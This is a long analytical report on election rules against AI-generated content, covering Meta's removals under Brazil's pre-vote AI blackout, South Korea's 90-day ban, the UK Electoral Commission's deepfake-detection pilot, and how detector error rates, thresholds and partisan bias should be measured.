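That evening, Jornal de Brasília's *Meta diz que veto do TSE a imagem de IA derrubou posts* (2026) reported that Meta had attributed the removal of posts by ministers and political activists to the court's ban on AI images. Meta recommended that users check their images and videos for signs of AI with C2PA Verify, a tool that reads a file's provenance metadata. Voting was over by the time the report appeared, so this advice was of little use to anyone whose post had disappeared in the last days of the campaign.

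*O Estado de S. Paulo* (Estadão), one of the country's largest newspapers, also lost posts. It told the TSE that Instagram had removed at least 31 of its election posts during the blackout, according to Diário do Centro do Mundo's *Estadão acusa Meta de censura nas redes e aciona TSE; entenda* (2026). They included posts about opinion polls and the deputies who had won seats. Removing the posts about the deputies is unlikely to have protected the vote, because the winners were already known.

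Meta reportedly blamed the removals on improper use of AI. Estadão replied that its posts were journalism, not propaganda, that it had not paid to promote them, and that they contained no synthetic voice, image or statement of any candidate or public figure. It said its social media team used Canva, a popular design program, for layout and illustration but did not generate the content with AI. If this account is accurate, the removals were false positives even under Brazil's very broad rule.

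If the ministers' posts contained AI-made pictures of candidates, Meta applied the rule to them correctly, however harmless the pictures were. Unlike Estadão's complaint, which is about Meta's software, a complaint about those posts would then be about the court's wording.

Other removals are harder to classify. *'Ninguém deveria perder o direito de se manifestar'* (Toledo, 2026) describes what happened to Marcelo Moutinho, a writer who had attended a rally for President Lula in Rio de Janeiro on 2 October. The rally reminded him of a diary he had kept during the 1989 election, when he was 17, and he posted about the diary, which also held a photograph of an actress and football tickets. Instagram blocked the post in Brazil, citing electoral rules without specifying which one. Moutinho said Instagram also restricted a story listing the candidates he planned to vote for.

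The blackout does not account for every such case. CTRL+Z, a Brazilian campaign group, collected more than a thousand reports of removals, restricted accounts and lost reach on Meta's platforms in the first half of October. Melo (2026) writes in *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem* that 22 per cent of these reports concerned accounts or posts censored with no explanation. According to CTRL+Z, Meta had placed some political posts in categories meant for child sexual exploitation, which is unrelated to the AI rule. Meta objected that the sample was small and deliberately selected. The total does not show how often Meta removed lawful posts, since people whose posts stayed up had no reason to write to CTRL+Z.

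### What the detector responded to

Metadata was the most likely trigger for at least some of the removals. Meta advises checking files with C2PA Verify, which would be pointless if its software ignored C2PA tags. *Eleições 2026 Inteligência Artificial*, Meta's campaign guide, also explains that the company adds an "AI info" label when it detects AI information in a post, and that this can include content made or edited with other companies' tools. A system that already uses such signals to label posts could easily use them to remove posts during a blackout.

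Such mistakes have happened before. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was putting a "Made with AI" label on real photographs after minor retouching, because editing programs had written an AI tag into the files. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which made the label less misleading. A vague label on the wrong photograph does limited damage, but softer wording would not help if the same signal led to the photograph's removal three days before an election.

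The evidence does not settle what happened to Estadão's posts. Canva offers both ordinary layout tools and generative ones, so a file from it might carry an AI tag or might not. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The program wrote a tag that overstated the use of AI, and Meta's software trusted it.
- Someone on the newspaper's team used a generative feature without realising it.
- The files had no tag, and a classifier mistook flat illustrations and bold lettering for AI images.

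The first requires a better reading of metadata, the second clearer warnings in design programs, and the third a different threshold or classifier. The files could probably show whether a tag was present, but Meta would have to disclose which signal it acted on. Caio Vieira Machado, a lawyer and Harvard researcher, told Toledo that outsiders have few ways to audit what platforms report about their moderation.

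Meta's guide describes how to label AI content and warns that Meta may remove unlabelled material, but it does not mention the 72-hour ban. A small campaign that followed the guide would have had no reason to expect its labelled posts to disappear on the Thursday before the vote.

Some posts came back, including Moutinho's post about the diary, which Instagram restored only after the first round. It is unclear whether Meta restored Estadão's 31 posts or the ministers' posts, or how many posts it removed in total under the blackout.

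### Before the runoff

The court had three weeks to respond before the second round on 25 October. Its main intervention concerned the reach of posts. On 16 October, in a case brought by Lula's campaign, the justices unanimously upheld an order that barred Meta from restricting the delivery of posts about the presidential candidates (Richter, 2026, *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*).

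Estadão's complaint became public on 22 October. The newspaper asked the court to prohibit further removals of journalism in similar circumstances, to make Meta adjust its moderation systems, and to require human review before Meta removed any more of the newspaper's posts. It had a good legal argument, because the blackout covers only content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, and the newspaper denied using synthetic versions of any of these. It is unclear whether the court ruled on the request before the runoff.

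On 23 October, O Dia's *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta e X explicarem tratamento de candidaturas* (2026) reported that the court had given Meta and X 24 hours to explain their use of AI, removal of posts and distribution of political content. iG's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (2026) reported that a justice had also ordered human review of one video that Instagram had removed. By then the second blackout had already begun, so even complete answers would have left almost no time to correct a faulty detector.

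The available procedure made a thorough inquiry difficult. The court noted in its judgment in the Lula campaign's case, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), that complaints of this type follow a summary procedure with no room for expert examination or complex technical evidence. A fast procedure suits a simple question, such as whether a notice gives the wrong polling date, but not a dispute about why a classifier flagged 31 newspaper graphics.

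Resolution 23.755 deals with this difficulty partly by shifting the burden of proof. If it would be too hard for a complainant to prove digital manipulation, the judge may require the person who posted the content to show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true. This is reasonable for a supposed leaked recording, since whoever posted it should know where it came from. It makes little sense for satire, because the maker of the puppet video could show how she used AI but could not prove that the minister sang about hospital money, a scene she invented.

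### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea has a narrower definition and a much longer ban. Under Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, the ban runs from 90 days before an election until polling day. During that time nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if the material is difficult to distinguish from reality, even if it is labelled. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, roughly 7,000 to 35,000 US dollars. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may publish such material with a label, and can face an administrative fine if they leave the label off.

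The realism requirement exempts the puppet video and probably most cartoons. But the ban covers realistic content whether or not it is false in any way that matters. In the 2022 presidential campaign, before the ban existed, Yoon Suk Yeol's team published an AI avatar of him that answered voters' questions, and openly presented it as AI. Under Article 82-8, a realistic avatar like that would be illegal for the last three months of a campaign, even though the candidate had approved every word. A candidate who had lost her voice would also be barred from campaigning with a realistic synthetic one in that period.

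The edited photograph is a less certain case. After an AI tool removes a litter bin, the picture looks entirely real, and the tool has made part of it. A sensible official would ignore the edit, but it is not clear from the article's wording that software should do the same.

The election commission, a state body, searches for violations itself. It said that for the 2024 general election, monitoring staff looked and listened for signs of forgery, ran detection software on suspicious items, and consulted outside AI experts about doubtful ones. By this account, people choose most of the posts and use software to check their judgment, which should catch some obvious mistakes. But posts the staff never look at are never tested. It is unclear which accounts and keywords the staff monitor, or what software score they treat as proof.

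The number of cases has grown enormously:

| Election | Illegal AI items or deletion requests |
|---|---|
| General election, April 2024 | 388 |
| Presidential election, June 2025 | 10,510 |
| Local elections, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May, a week before the vote |

The 2025 total was 27 times the 2024 total, even though campaigners had less time than usual because the presidential election took place only 60 days after a court removed Yoon from office. AI video tools had become much cheaper and better by then. The commission may also have searched harder, and a single popular clip can produce hundreds of copies, each of which may count separately. The local elections involved thousands of contests across the country, so a similar total there probably means far fewer items per candidate.

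These numbers don't measure how many of the posts would have deceived anyone. Because the article bans labelled content too, a forged confession and a labelled video of a candidate dancing count the same. The commission has filed very few criminal complaints, which suggests that most items were minor, but it may also be because the authors were anonymous and hard to find. A breakdown by type of content, with labelled and unlabelled items counted separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

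### What supporters of a broad ban answer

Speed is a serious practical argument for these bans. In the last days of a campaign, an official may not have time before the polls close to decide whether a clip is satire, whether a remark was genuine and whether voters will believe it. Asking only whether someone used AI is faster. Nunes Marques gave a similar reason for the Brazilian blackout, which he said would keep "unwanted surprises" out of the most critical period of the election.

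They also argue that a broad rule is fairer. An official who may remove only "misleading" posts can apply that label to the opposition's posts and not to the government's. A ban on all AI content leaves less room for such bias and gives candidates a clear instruction to stop publishing synthetic material on Thursday. That clarity also helps the ban meet the UN Human Rights Committee's requirement that a law be precise enough to follow.

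Finally, they can say that the burden is small. Nobody needs AI to criticise a minister, since the satirist could draw the puppet by hand and a campaign could use ordinary photographs for four days. Labels are a weak alternative, because people can crop them out or scroll past them, and listeners may remember a cloned voice longer than the notice that it was artificial.

The argument that a temporary ban is only a small burden is much stronger for Brazil's four days than for South Korea's 90. But even a four-day ban affects more material than the argument assumes, because AI editing has become so common. Phones and design programs now include it by default, and people often use it without thinking of it as AI. A ban that seems aimed at fakes can therefore also cover the work of a newspaper's graphics department. It also affects people unequally, since a large campaign can hire a film crew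 for the last week and a volunteer with a phone cannot.

The claim about fairness is only partly right. Under a broad ban, officials no longer have to judge what is true, but someone still decides which signals count as evidence of AI, how to treat a lightly edited photograph and which accounts to check first. In Brazil, those decisions passed to Meta, which did not publish them. A precise law helps a candidate less if the software applies a different, secret rule.

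A broad ban is also hard to justify as necessary, because a narrower rule would work just as well against the fake polling notice or the forged confession. The additional posts a broad ban covers are labelled, harmless or obviously satirical. Defenders of the ban have to show that officials and platforms cannot separate these posts from the dangerous ones in time, but the Brazilian court had already set out a usable test of realism a month before the vote.

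### A narrower rule for the same software

A legislature can keep much of the speed of a broad ban by separating what the law forbids from what triggers a review. The law would forbid a realistic depiction of a real candidate saying or doing something that did not happen, if someone presents it as genuine. An AI tag or a high classifier score would send a post to a reviewer but would not be enough to remove it. The tag is well suited to this use because it can narrow a million posts to a number that people can review.

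The wording should also deal explicitly with common harmless cases. It could exempt changes to colour, sound quality and background that do not alter what a person appears to say or do, as well as graphics that do not synthetically depict a person. Where a file carries C2PA metadata, the rule could require platforms to distinguish a fully generated image from a photograph with a small edit. These exemptions will let some deception through. Someone could edit the background of a photograph to place a candidate at a rally she never attended, so the exemption has to depend on what the picture appears to show and not on which tool changed it.

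A commission can test a draft rule before anyone builds software to apply it. It could collect a few hundred posts from the last election, including satire, retouched photographs and newspaper graphics, and ask several lawyers and reviewers to apply the draft separately. If they disagree about a large share of the posts, the rule is too vague, and a classifier trained on their answers will reproduce the inconsistency. If they agree that the rule forbids a post they all consider harmless, the rule is too broad. Testing Brazil's blackout this way in February might have revealed that it was too broad while the wording could still be changed.

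## Measuring errors and setting the threshold

Once reviewers agree on which posts a rule forbids, an authority can use their verdicts to test its software. Officials and companies usually announce accuracy, the share of items that the software classified correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to what will happen in a campaign because forbidden posts can be rare. If 100 of a million posts are deepfakes, software that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is a much better guide to the work an election commission will face.

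### What 92 per cent accuracy means

Precision depends on three numbers. Call the base rate p, the false positive rate f, and the detection rate s, which is the share of the deepfakes that the software catches. Deepfakes make up a share p of the posts, so the correct flags are ps of the total. Genuine posts make up 1 − p, so the wrong flags are (1 − p)f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives:

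precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The detector from South Korea's interior ministry illustrates the formula. According to Ahn, it examines the overall flow of a video while looking for traces of manipulation in particular areas such as faces. Suppose its reported accuracy of about 92 per cent means that it classifies 92 per cent of fakes and 92 per cent of genuine posts correctly, so that s is 0.92 and f is 0.08. In a million posts with 100 deepfakes, it would catch 92 deepfakes and flag 79,992 genuine posts. Precision would be about 0.1 per cent, or one correct flag in 870.

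The even split is an assumption, because the ministry gave only one figure. If half the items in its test were fake, all three rows of this table would count as 92 per cent accuracy:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Deepfakes caught, of 100 | Genuine posts flagged, of 999,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 99 | 149,985 | 0.07% |
| 92% | 8% | 92 | 79,992 | 0.11% |
| 85% | 1% | 85 | 9,999 | 0.84% |

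The top row has 15 times as many wrong flags as the bottom row. An election official would much prefer the bottom row, even though it misses more fakes, but no one can tell from the ministry's figure which row is closest to the truth. An overall rate can also hide a higher rate for a particular party's posts.

The table assumes that the software scans everything. In 2024, by contrast, staff at the South Korean election commission ran software only on items that were already suspected. With the same detection rate of 92 per cent and false-positive rate of 8 per cent, precision is 92 per cent if half the files tested are fake, and 56 per cent if one in ten is. The real figures would probably be lower, because genuine clips that arouse suspicion often look odd, and the same oddities may cause the software to flag them.

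It is unclear whether officials used the ministry's detector in the local elections of June 2026 to scan posts in bulk or only to check suspect files, and how often it was wrong. For at least half of the flags from bulk scanning to be correct at this base rate, the false positive rate could be no higher than about 0.009 per cent, or one mistake in roughly 11,000 genuine posts.

The base rate also depends on what the software is meant to detect. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, analysed images that WhatsApp users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated from around the 2024 general election. At least about 1.1 per cent were AI-generated, and nearly all of these were harmless, mainly greetings, devotional pictures and patriotic art. If a detector with the Korean figures searched a million such images for anything made by AI,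 its precision would be about 11 per cent. That is a hundred times the precision in the deepfake example, but nearly all the correct flags would be for harmless images. An authority that reports precision therefore has to say what it counted as a correct flag.

### The UK pilot

From April to June 2026, the UK's Electoral Commission piloted its own software with the Home Office's innovation unit, the Accelerated Capability Environment. The pilot covered the 7 May elections in England, Scotland and Wales, but not Northern Ireland. According to the Electoral Commission, the system looked for fake recordings meant to deceive people about the election or about what a candidate had said or done. The commission could refer a post to the police or ask platforms to remove it, but could not remove anything itself.

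International IDEA's *Country Profile* of the UK describes the three parts of the plan. A detection tool would assess whether material was authentic. A monitoring tool would scan platforms for recurring narratives and signs that accounts were coordinating to spread them. The commission would store flagged posts and their metadata in an "evidence locker", for use by the police or in its own reports after the election. The tools produced confidence scores, and analysts reviewed every flag.

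The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave the results at a party conference in October 2026, as Ball reports. The AI analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Analysts judged ten of these seriously misleading, and the commission referred them to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said the posts had not had a "giant effect".

The commission therefore acted on 6.8 per cent of the flags. This is a lower limit for the software's precision, if the ten were all deepfakes, and the true figure could be much higher. The other 137 need not all be detector errors, because an analyst could have several reasons to take no action on a real deepfake:

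- It was obvious satire or carried a clear label.
- It was a copy of a post that the commission had already dealt with.
- It was deceptive but too trivial to matter.
- It broke no law. When a fake video in October 2025 showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, the police told him that it did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to Mortimer.

Harmless fakes are common. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined 112 false or misleading items made or altered with AI that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. It found that 66 of them (58.9 per cent) had little or no potential to cause specific harm. The items were not a random sample, so the percentage does not apply directly to the pilot. But if the commission's analysts used a similar standard, they would have dropped many correctly identified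 fakes. Counting the 137 by the reason each was dropped would show how many were errors.

The UK system flagged surprisingly few posts, only 147 of three million. At the Korean detector's assumed false positive rate of 8 per cent, it would have flagged about 240,000 genuine posts. Even if all 147 flags were mistakes, it wrongly flagged only 0.005 per cent of the posts it analysed. The commission may have set a very high threshold, most of the posts may have been text, or the monitoring tool may have discarded most of them before they reached the deepfake detector. If only 20,000 posts contained relevant audio or video, 147 flags would be 0.7 per cent of those, which is still low but much less surprising. An outsider would need to know how many posts reached each stage to interpret the result.

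### What the pilot missed

Nobody can calculate the pilot's detection rate from Rangarajan's figures, because they omit the number of deepfakes among the roughly three million posts that the software did not flag. Checking a random sample of those posts would still leave considerable uncertainty. If analysts checked 3,000 and found no deepfakes, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged posts was a deepfake, which allows for almost 3,000 missed deepfakes in three million posts. If they checked 30,000 and found none, the same calculation would allow for almost 300.

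Analysts could estimate how many fakes the system misses with less work by concentrating on posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. They could also add known fakes to the incoming material, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the system catches. Or they could compare the system's flags with a list that someone else compiled. If candidates and fact-checkers found 20 deepfakes on the monitored accounts, and the software had flagged 12 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent. This estimate would be too high if both lists mostly contained the most popular fakes, which are easier to find.

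After the vote, the Electoral Commission promised in its *Post poll statement* (2026) to assess the "prevalence and impact" of false information and publish its findings in the autumn. Its report on the English elections came out in September. *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026), a University of Birmingham summary of that report, says the pilot found no evidence that political deepfakes were widespread. But around one in ten voters told the commission they had seen deepfake material. In Wales, the figure was 12 per cent, according to *Over half of Senedd candidates experienced abuse during election campaign* (Betteley, 2026).

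A poll of more than 2,000 voters by the think tank Demos produced a much higher number. Lepper (2026), in *Almost one in three voters saw ‘deepfake’ AI content of candidates*, reports that 30 per cent said they had seen a deepfake or AI-generated item about a candidate or politician before the May elections. Cooke (2026) adds in The Independent that 16 per cent reported seeing political deepfakes more than five times, and that people most often named Labour and Reform leaders as the targets. Demos concluded that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds".

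The surveys and the pilot can both be right because they measured different things. Demos asked about any AI-generated item about a politician, which would include an openly fake video of a party leader dancing. The commission's software searched for a narrower category and could not detect what people shared in private groups. One popular video can also account for thousands of viewers. Some respondents may have taken real footage for AI, and others may not have recognised the fakes they saw.

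The pilot is better evidence about how common serious fakes were in the posts it collected. The software found ten. If it caught nine in ten of the serious fakes, it missed about one. If it caught only one in ten, there were about 100 in total, which is still a tiny share of three million posts. Serious fakes were therefore rare in these posts even if the detector was quite bad, but the pilot doesn't show whether they were rare in accounts and groups that the commission never monitored.

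Rangarajan told Eichler before the elections that the commission would judge the pilot by its actions, such as correcting false claims quickly, and did not offer error rates as a measure of success. Speed matters because the commission wants to warn candidates within three hours of a deepfake's appearance, but a commission could respond quickly to every flag and never learn that its software had missed most of the deepfakes. It could also look busier by lowering the threshold so that the software flagged more content.

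### Detectors outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested detectors on material where they know which items are fake, so they can measure both kinds of error. They usually report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC makes it easy to compare detectors because it does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, but for the same reason a commission can't work out from AUC alone how many of its flags will be right.

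Deepfake detectors do very well on standard research collections. *AuViRe* (2025) describes one that looks for mismatches between speech and lip movements, with an AUC above 0.99 on two such collections. On videos from social media, its AUC fell to 0.755. The paper attributes the drop to compression, varied lighting and subtler forgeries.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found a similar loss across many detectors. Its dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Commercial detectors did better, but worse than human forensic analysts. No commercial detector reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The Korean ministry's 92 per cent would have beaten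 every commercial product in that test. Detectors have improved since 2024, which may explain the higher figure, but the ministry may also have used easier material.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos, mostly American, that had spread on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Journalists or fact-checkers had verified each one, and the collection included genuine images that people had wrongly called fake. The best detectors from universities and government reached an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos, so they would rank a fake above a genuine item only about three times in four. Paid detectors generally did better than free ones, perhaps because their makers update them more often. Because the collection is small, a difference of a few points is not a good reason for an authority to choose one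 product over another.

*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, compares 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians with 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The generated clips came from eight openly available video models, and the real ones from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. Published detectors trained on general video had AUCs between 0.448 and 0.781, so the worst did slightly worse than guessing, which would score 0.5.

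For a commission, the result about thresholds is more important. Cakiroglu and colleagues set thresholds that, based on the detectors' training data, should have wrongly flagged 5 per cent of real clips. On real political footage, the published detectors wrongly flagged 10.6 to 15.1 per cent. With 10,000 genuine campaign videos, an official who expected 500 wrong flags would have received between 1,060 and 1,510. The team's own detector was better, with an AUC of 0.941, but it still flagged 8 per cent of the real clips. An authority therefore has to set its threshold using genuine political footage from its own country rather than rely on the supplier's setting.

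**Compression.** Platforms shrink and compress what people upload, which can erase the faint traces that detectors look for. Most of the images Lin and colleagues collected were only 720p or 480p. Compression can also inflate laboratory scores. If the genuine photographs in a test set are compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression, but this clue disappears once a platform has compressed everything. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports that later analysis found such shortcuts in a well-known image benchmark.

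But compression doesn't explain the whole loss. When Cakiroglu and colleagues reduced 924 of their real clips to 480p and compressed them again, no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.05. New kinds of forgery and unfamiliar scenes probably matter at least as much.

Training detectors on degraded video can greatly improve their performance. *AV-Deepfake1M++* (2025) describes a competition with video that the organisers had deliberately degraded to resemble real conditions. An older program for finding the fake segment within a video scored 14.7 on this collection, down from 96.3 on an earlier one. In the separate task of deciding whether a whole video was fake, a basic detector had an AUC of 0.55, while the winning team reached 0.98 after training on videos degraded in the same ways. The winning score shows what is possible when an authority can predict what kinds of video it will face.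 It may not be able to predict this in a campaign, when a new video generator can appear a month before the vote.

**Smaller languages.** Detectors that analyse speech may do worse in languages that were rare in their training data. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* included items in 52 languages, but its headline results combine them and so do not show how much of the loss came from language. Even if its 56.5 hours of audio were divided equally, each language would have only about an hour. The UK pilot covered Wales, but it is unclear whether anyone tested the software on Welsh speech. A basic test would not be expensive. If a detector flagged none of 300 genuine Welsh clips, the commission could be 95 per cent confident that the detector's false positive rate for similar clips was below about 1 per cent.

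### Language models as classifiers

Large language models have different strengths from deepfake detectors. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about matters such as rigged voting machines, even under pressure. But most chatbots misjudged whether AI-made election images were authentic, including images they had generated themselves. Chatbots failed again in a follow-up test after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer free detection tools.

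These were ordinary chatbots, and a model trained specifically to find fakes could do better. Lin and colleagues found that most of the image-reading models they tested coped well with common changes such as compression. For now, an authority could reasonably use a language model to compare a post's text with the official voting rules, and a separate detector to examine the picture or sound.

The text side also needs checking. Claude correctly rejected a claim that one bribed election worker could rig a vote, but it also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. According to Ahmed, no state requires this. The error did little harm in a conversation, but a classifier that made the same error might flag a truthful post saying that counting had started without observers.

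The results for images give some support to the UK ministers who rejected a ban on political deepfakes because there was no reliable way to identify AI content. A detector's score alone is weak evidence that a clip is fake. But an authority will often have other evidence, as Ireland's election commission did in the Connolly case.

### What a threshold should cost

No detector avoids both false positives and false negatives, so someone has to decide how many of each to accept. Sekwenz and Gsenger (2025), in *Mapping Compliance*, raise this question about EU rules on political content and also ask how to measure the errors. Decision theory offers a simple way to choose if the authority can say how bad each kind of error is.

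Let q be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Call the cost of a wrong removal C_fp and the cost of a miss C_fn. If the authority removes the post, there is a 1 − q chance that this is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C_fp. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is qC_fn. Removal is the better choice when leaving the post up would cost more, which happens when:

q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

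If a wrong removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9, so the authority should remove a post only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to break the rule. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The formula requires a political and legal judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. The UK's Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), a statutory committee set up by the regulator Ofcom, warns of threats from disinformation but "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting". This supports a high threshold for removal, though the committee was writing about false information in general and gave no ratio between the two harms. Rangarajan, however, thinks that a fake like the Connolly video would move a significant number of votes in a British election. Failing to remove one might well be worse than a wrong removal, but the threshold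 would hardly matter, because the commission could be almost certain that the video was false.

Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong removal and the harm of a miss, whether or not anyone has thought about it. A commission that removes posts at 0.5 treats a wrong removal as no worse than a miss. If officials write down the ratio before the campaign, they have to defend it and will find it harder to change when a particular candidate complains. Some people will object to putting numbers on free speech at all, and they are right that nobody can measure the harm of a wrongly removed joke precisely and that a favourable calculation does not make a removal lawful.

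The formula also quantifies the incentive that one-sided penalties, such as those in Brazil's AI blackout, create for platforms. If leaving an unlawful post up costs a company 99 times as much as removing a lawful one, its best threshold is 0.01.

Each possible response should have its own threshold. Privately asking a candidate whether a recording is genuine does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, since she can answer in a minute and no post is removed. If missing a fake is nine times worse than sending a needless message, the commission should message her whenever the probability that the recording is fake exceeds 0.1. A post with a probability of 0.4 would then lead to a message but not a removal. The threshold for a public warning should fall between those for a message and a removal, because wrongly calling a genuine recording fake can harm whoever published it.

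Notification can also raise the threshold for removal, because the harm attributed to a miss should include only what removal would still prevent. If the candidate's denial has already prevented half the harm, the ratio in the first example changes from 9:1 to 9:0.5, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to about 0.95.

The notification threshold has a practical lower limit. Among posts just above 0.1, nine messages in ten will be mistaken, and candidates who receive dozens of them will stop reading. Each unnecessary message therefore does more harm as a commission sends more of them.

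### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule uses probabilities, but a classifier's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that about 90 per cent of posts scored 0.9 belong to the category. To check this, an authority can group posts by score, have reviewers judge them without seeing the scores, and compare the reviewers' judgements with the scores. If only 60 per cent of the posts scored around 0.9 belong to the category, the authority should treat that score as a probability of 0.6.

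This takes more data than a small pilot provides. If the UK's 147 flags were spread evenly over ten bands of scores, each band would have about 15 posts. If 13 of the 15 posts in one band were deepfakes, the true share for that band could still be anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent, which is too wide to show whether a removal threshold of 0.9 had been met. Reviewers would also have to judge a sample of unflagged posts, because the flags cover only the highest scores.

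A detector can be perfectly calibrated in the laboratory and badly wrong in use, because the base rate has changed. Developers often test on sets in which about half the items are fake. In such a set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the item is fake. If only one post in 10,000 is fake, the odds before looking at the score are 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence raises them only to 9 to 9,999. The table shows what this does to three high scores:

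| Score, calibrated on a half-fake test set | Probability if 1 post in 10 is fake | Probability if 1 post in 10,000 is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 9% |

At the lower base rate, the authority would need a score of about 0.99999 to be 90 per cent sure that a post is fake. Few test sets are large enough to show that a detector's scores are reliable at that level. A commission that scans everything therefore can't justify automatic removal with an uncorrected laboratory score, however high. It can still use the score to decide which posts an analyst should look at first.

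Even a calibrated deepfake score gives only the probability that a clip is synthetic, so the authority must also judge whether the post breaks the rule. Suppose the corrected score is 0.95 for the alleged recording of the health minister boasting about stolen money, and an analyst thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that whoever posted it was presenting it as real. The probability of a violation is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57. Under the thresholds in the examples above, the commission should contact the minister immediately and leave the recording up while it looks for better evidence.

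## Testing whether mistakes fall more on one side

An election commission can choose its threshold carefully, achieve a low false positive rate overall, and still wrongly flag one party's posts much more often than another's. This can happen without any official steering the system. To detect it, the commission has to measure its errors separately for each party and compare rates as well as totals.

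### Counts and rates

The table compares two hypothetical classifiers. One has a higher false positive rate for opposition posts. The other has the same rate for both sides, but the opposition writes three times as many posts.

| Classifier | Side | Lawful posts | False positive rate | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rates | Government | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| Unequal rates | Opposition | 10,000 | 1.5% | 150 |
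| Equal rates | Government | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Equal rates | Opposition | 30,000 | 1% | 300 |

Both classifiers wrongly flag three times as many opposition posts as government posts, so a journalist who counted only wrongful removals could not tell the classifiers apart. Only the unequal error rates are a fault in the classifier, because they make a lawful opposition post three times as likely to be flagged as a lawful government post. When the rates are equal, every lawful post runs the same risk, and more of the opposition's posts are wrongly flagged because it posts more.

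In the equal-rates case, the commission could reduce the harm by raising the threshold for everyone, but retraining the classifier to treat the parties alike would not help. If the higher threshold halved the false positive rate to 0.5%, it would spare 150 opposition posts and 50 government posts, but the classifier would miss more deepfakes.

### How errors tilt by accident

A classifier learns from labels people gave to earlier posts, so it can learn their prejudices. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes a 2022 experiment by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which people with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Labels could be politically biased in the same way if a commission hired all its labellers from one city that votes heavily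 for one party.

Labellers' backgrounds may matter less than this suggests. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from three large language models with labels from people in different demographic groups, on four tasks. The models' labels were not consistently closer to any one group's. Agreement between models and people was lowest on texts that people themselves disagreed about. The results are reassuring about clear cases, but people often disagree about campaign posts, and the study compared demographic groups, not supporters of different parties.

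The evidence on dialect is stronger. The same review describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested the widely used classifier toxic-bert and found that its toxicity scores were on average 1.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English. Its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. With differences like these, a classifier that applies the same threshold to everyone will still flag African American English more often.

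Toxicity scores can also differ by language. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research showing that the same content often scores higher in German than in other languages. These results are about abusive language, so they matter most to an authority that looks for threats or hate speech against candidates.

A bias against a language becomes a bias against a party when the party's supporters use that language more than other people do. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of lawful English posts and 3% of lawful Welsh ones. Even without any information about parties, it would wrongly flag 1.8% of lawful posts from a party that writes 40% of them in Welsh, compared with 1.1% for a party that writes 5% in Welsh.

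Using official statements as the standard of truth can also skew mistakes toward one side. Suppose the health ministry announces that waiting lists have fallen, and the opposition, using a different but reasonable measure, says they have risen. Software that checks posts against ministry announcements will flag the opposition's posts and pass the government's. Official views can also change. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as President Biden ordered a new inquiry into the origin of the virus.

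There seems to be no good estimate of how often reliance on ministry announcements leads to wrongful flags in election monitoring. These errors are also unusually hard to detect, because reviewers who rely on the same announcements will count the wrongful flags as correct. A fair test needs reviewers who can look at other evidence.

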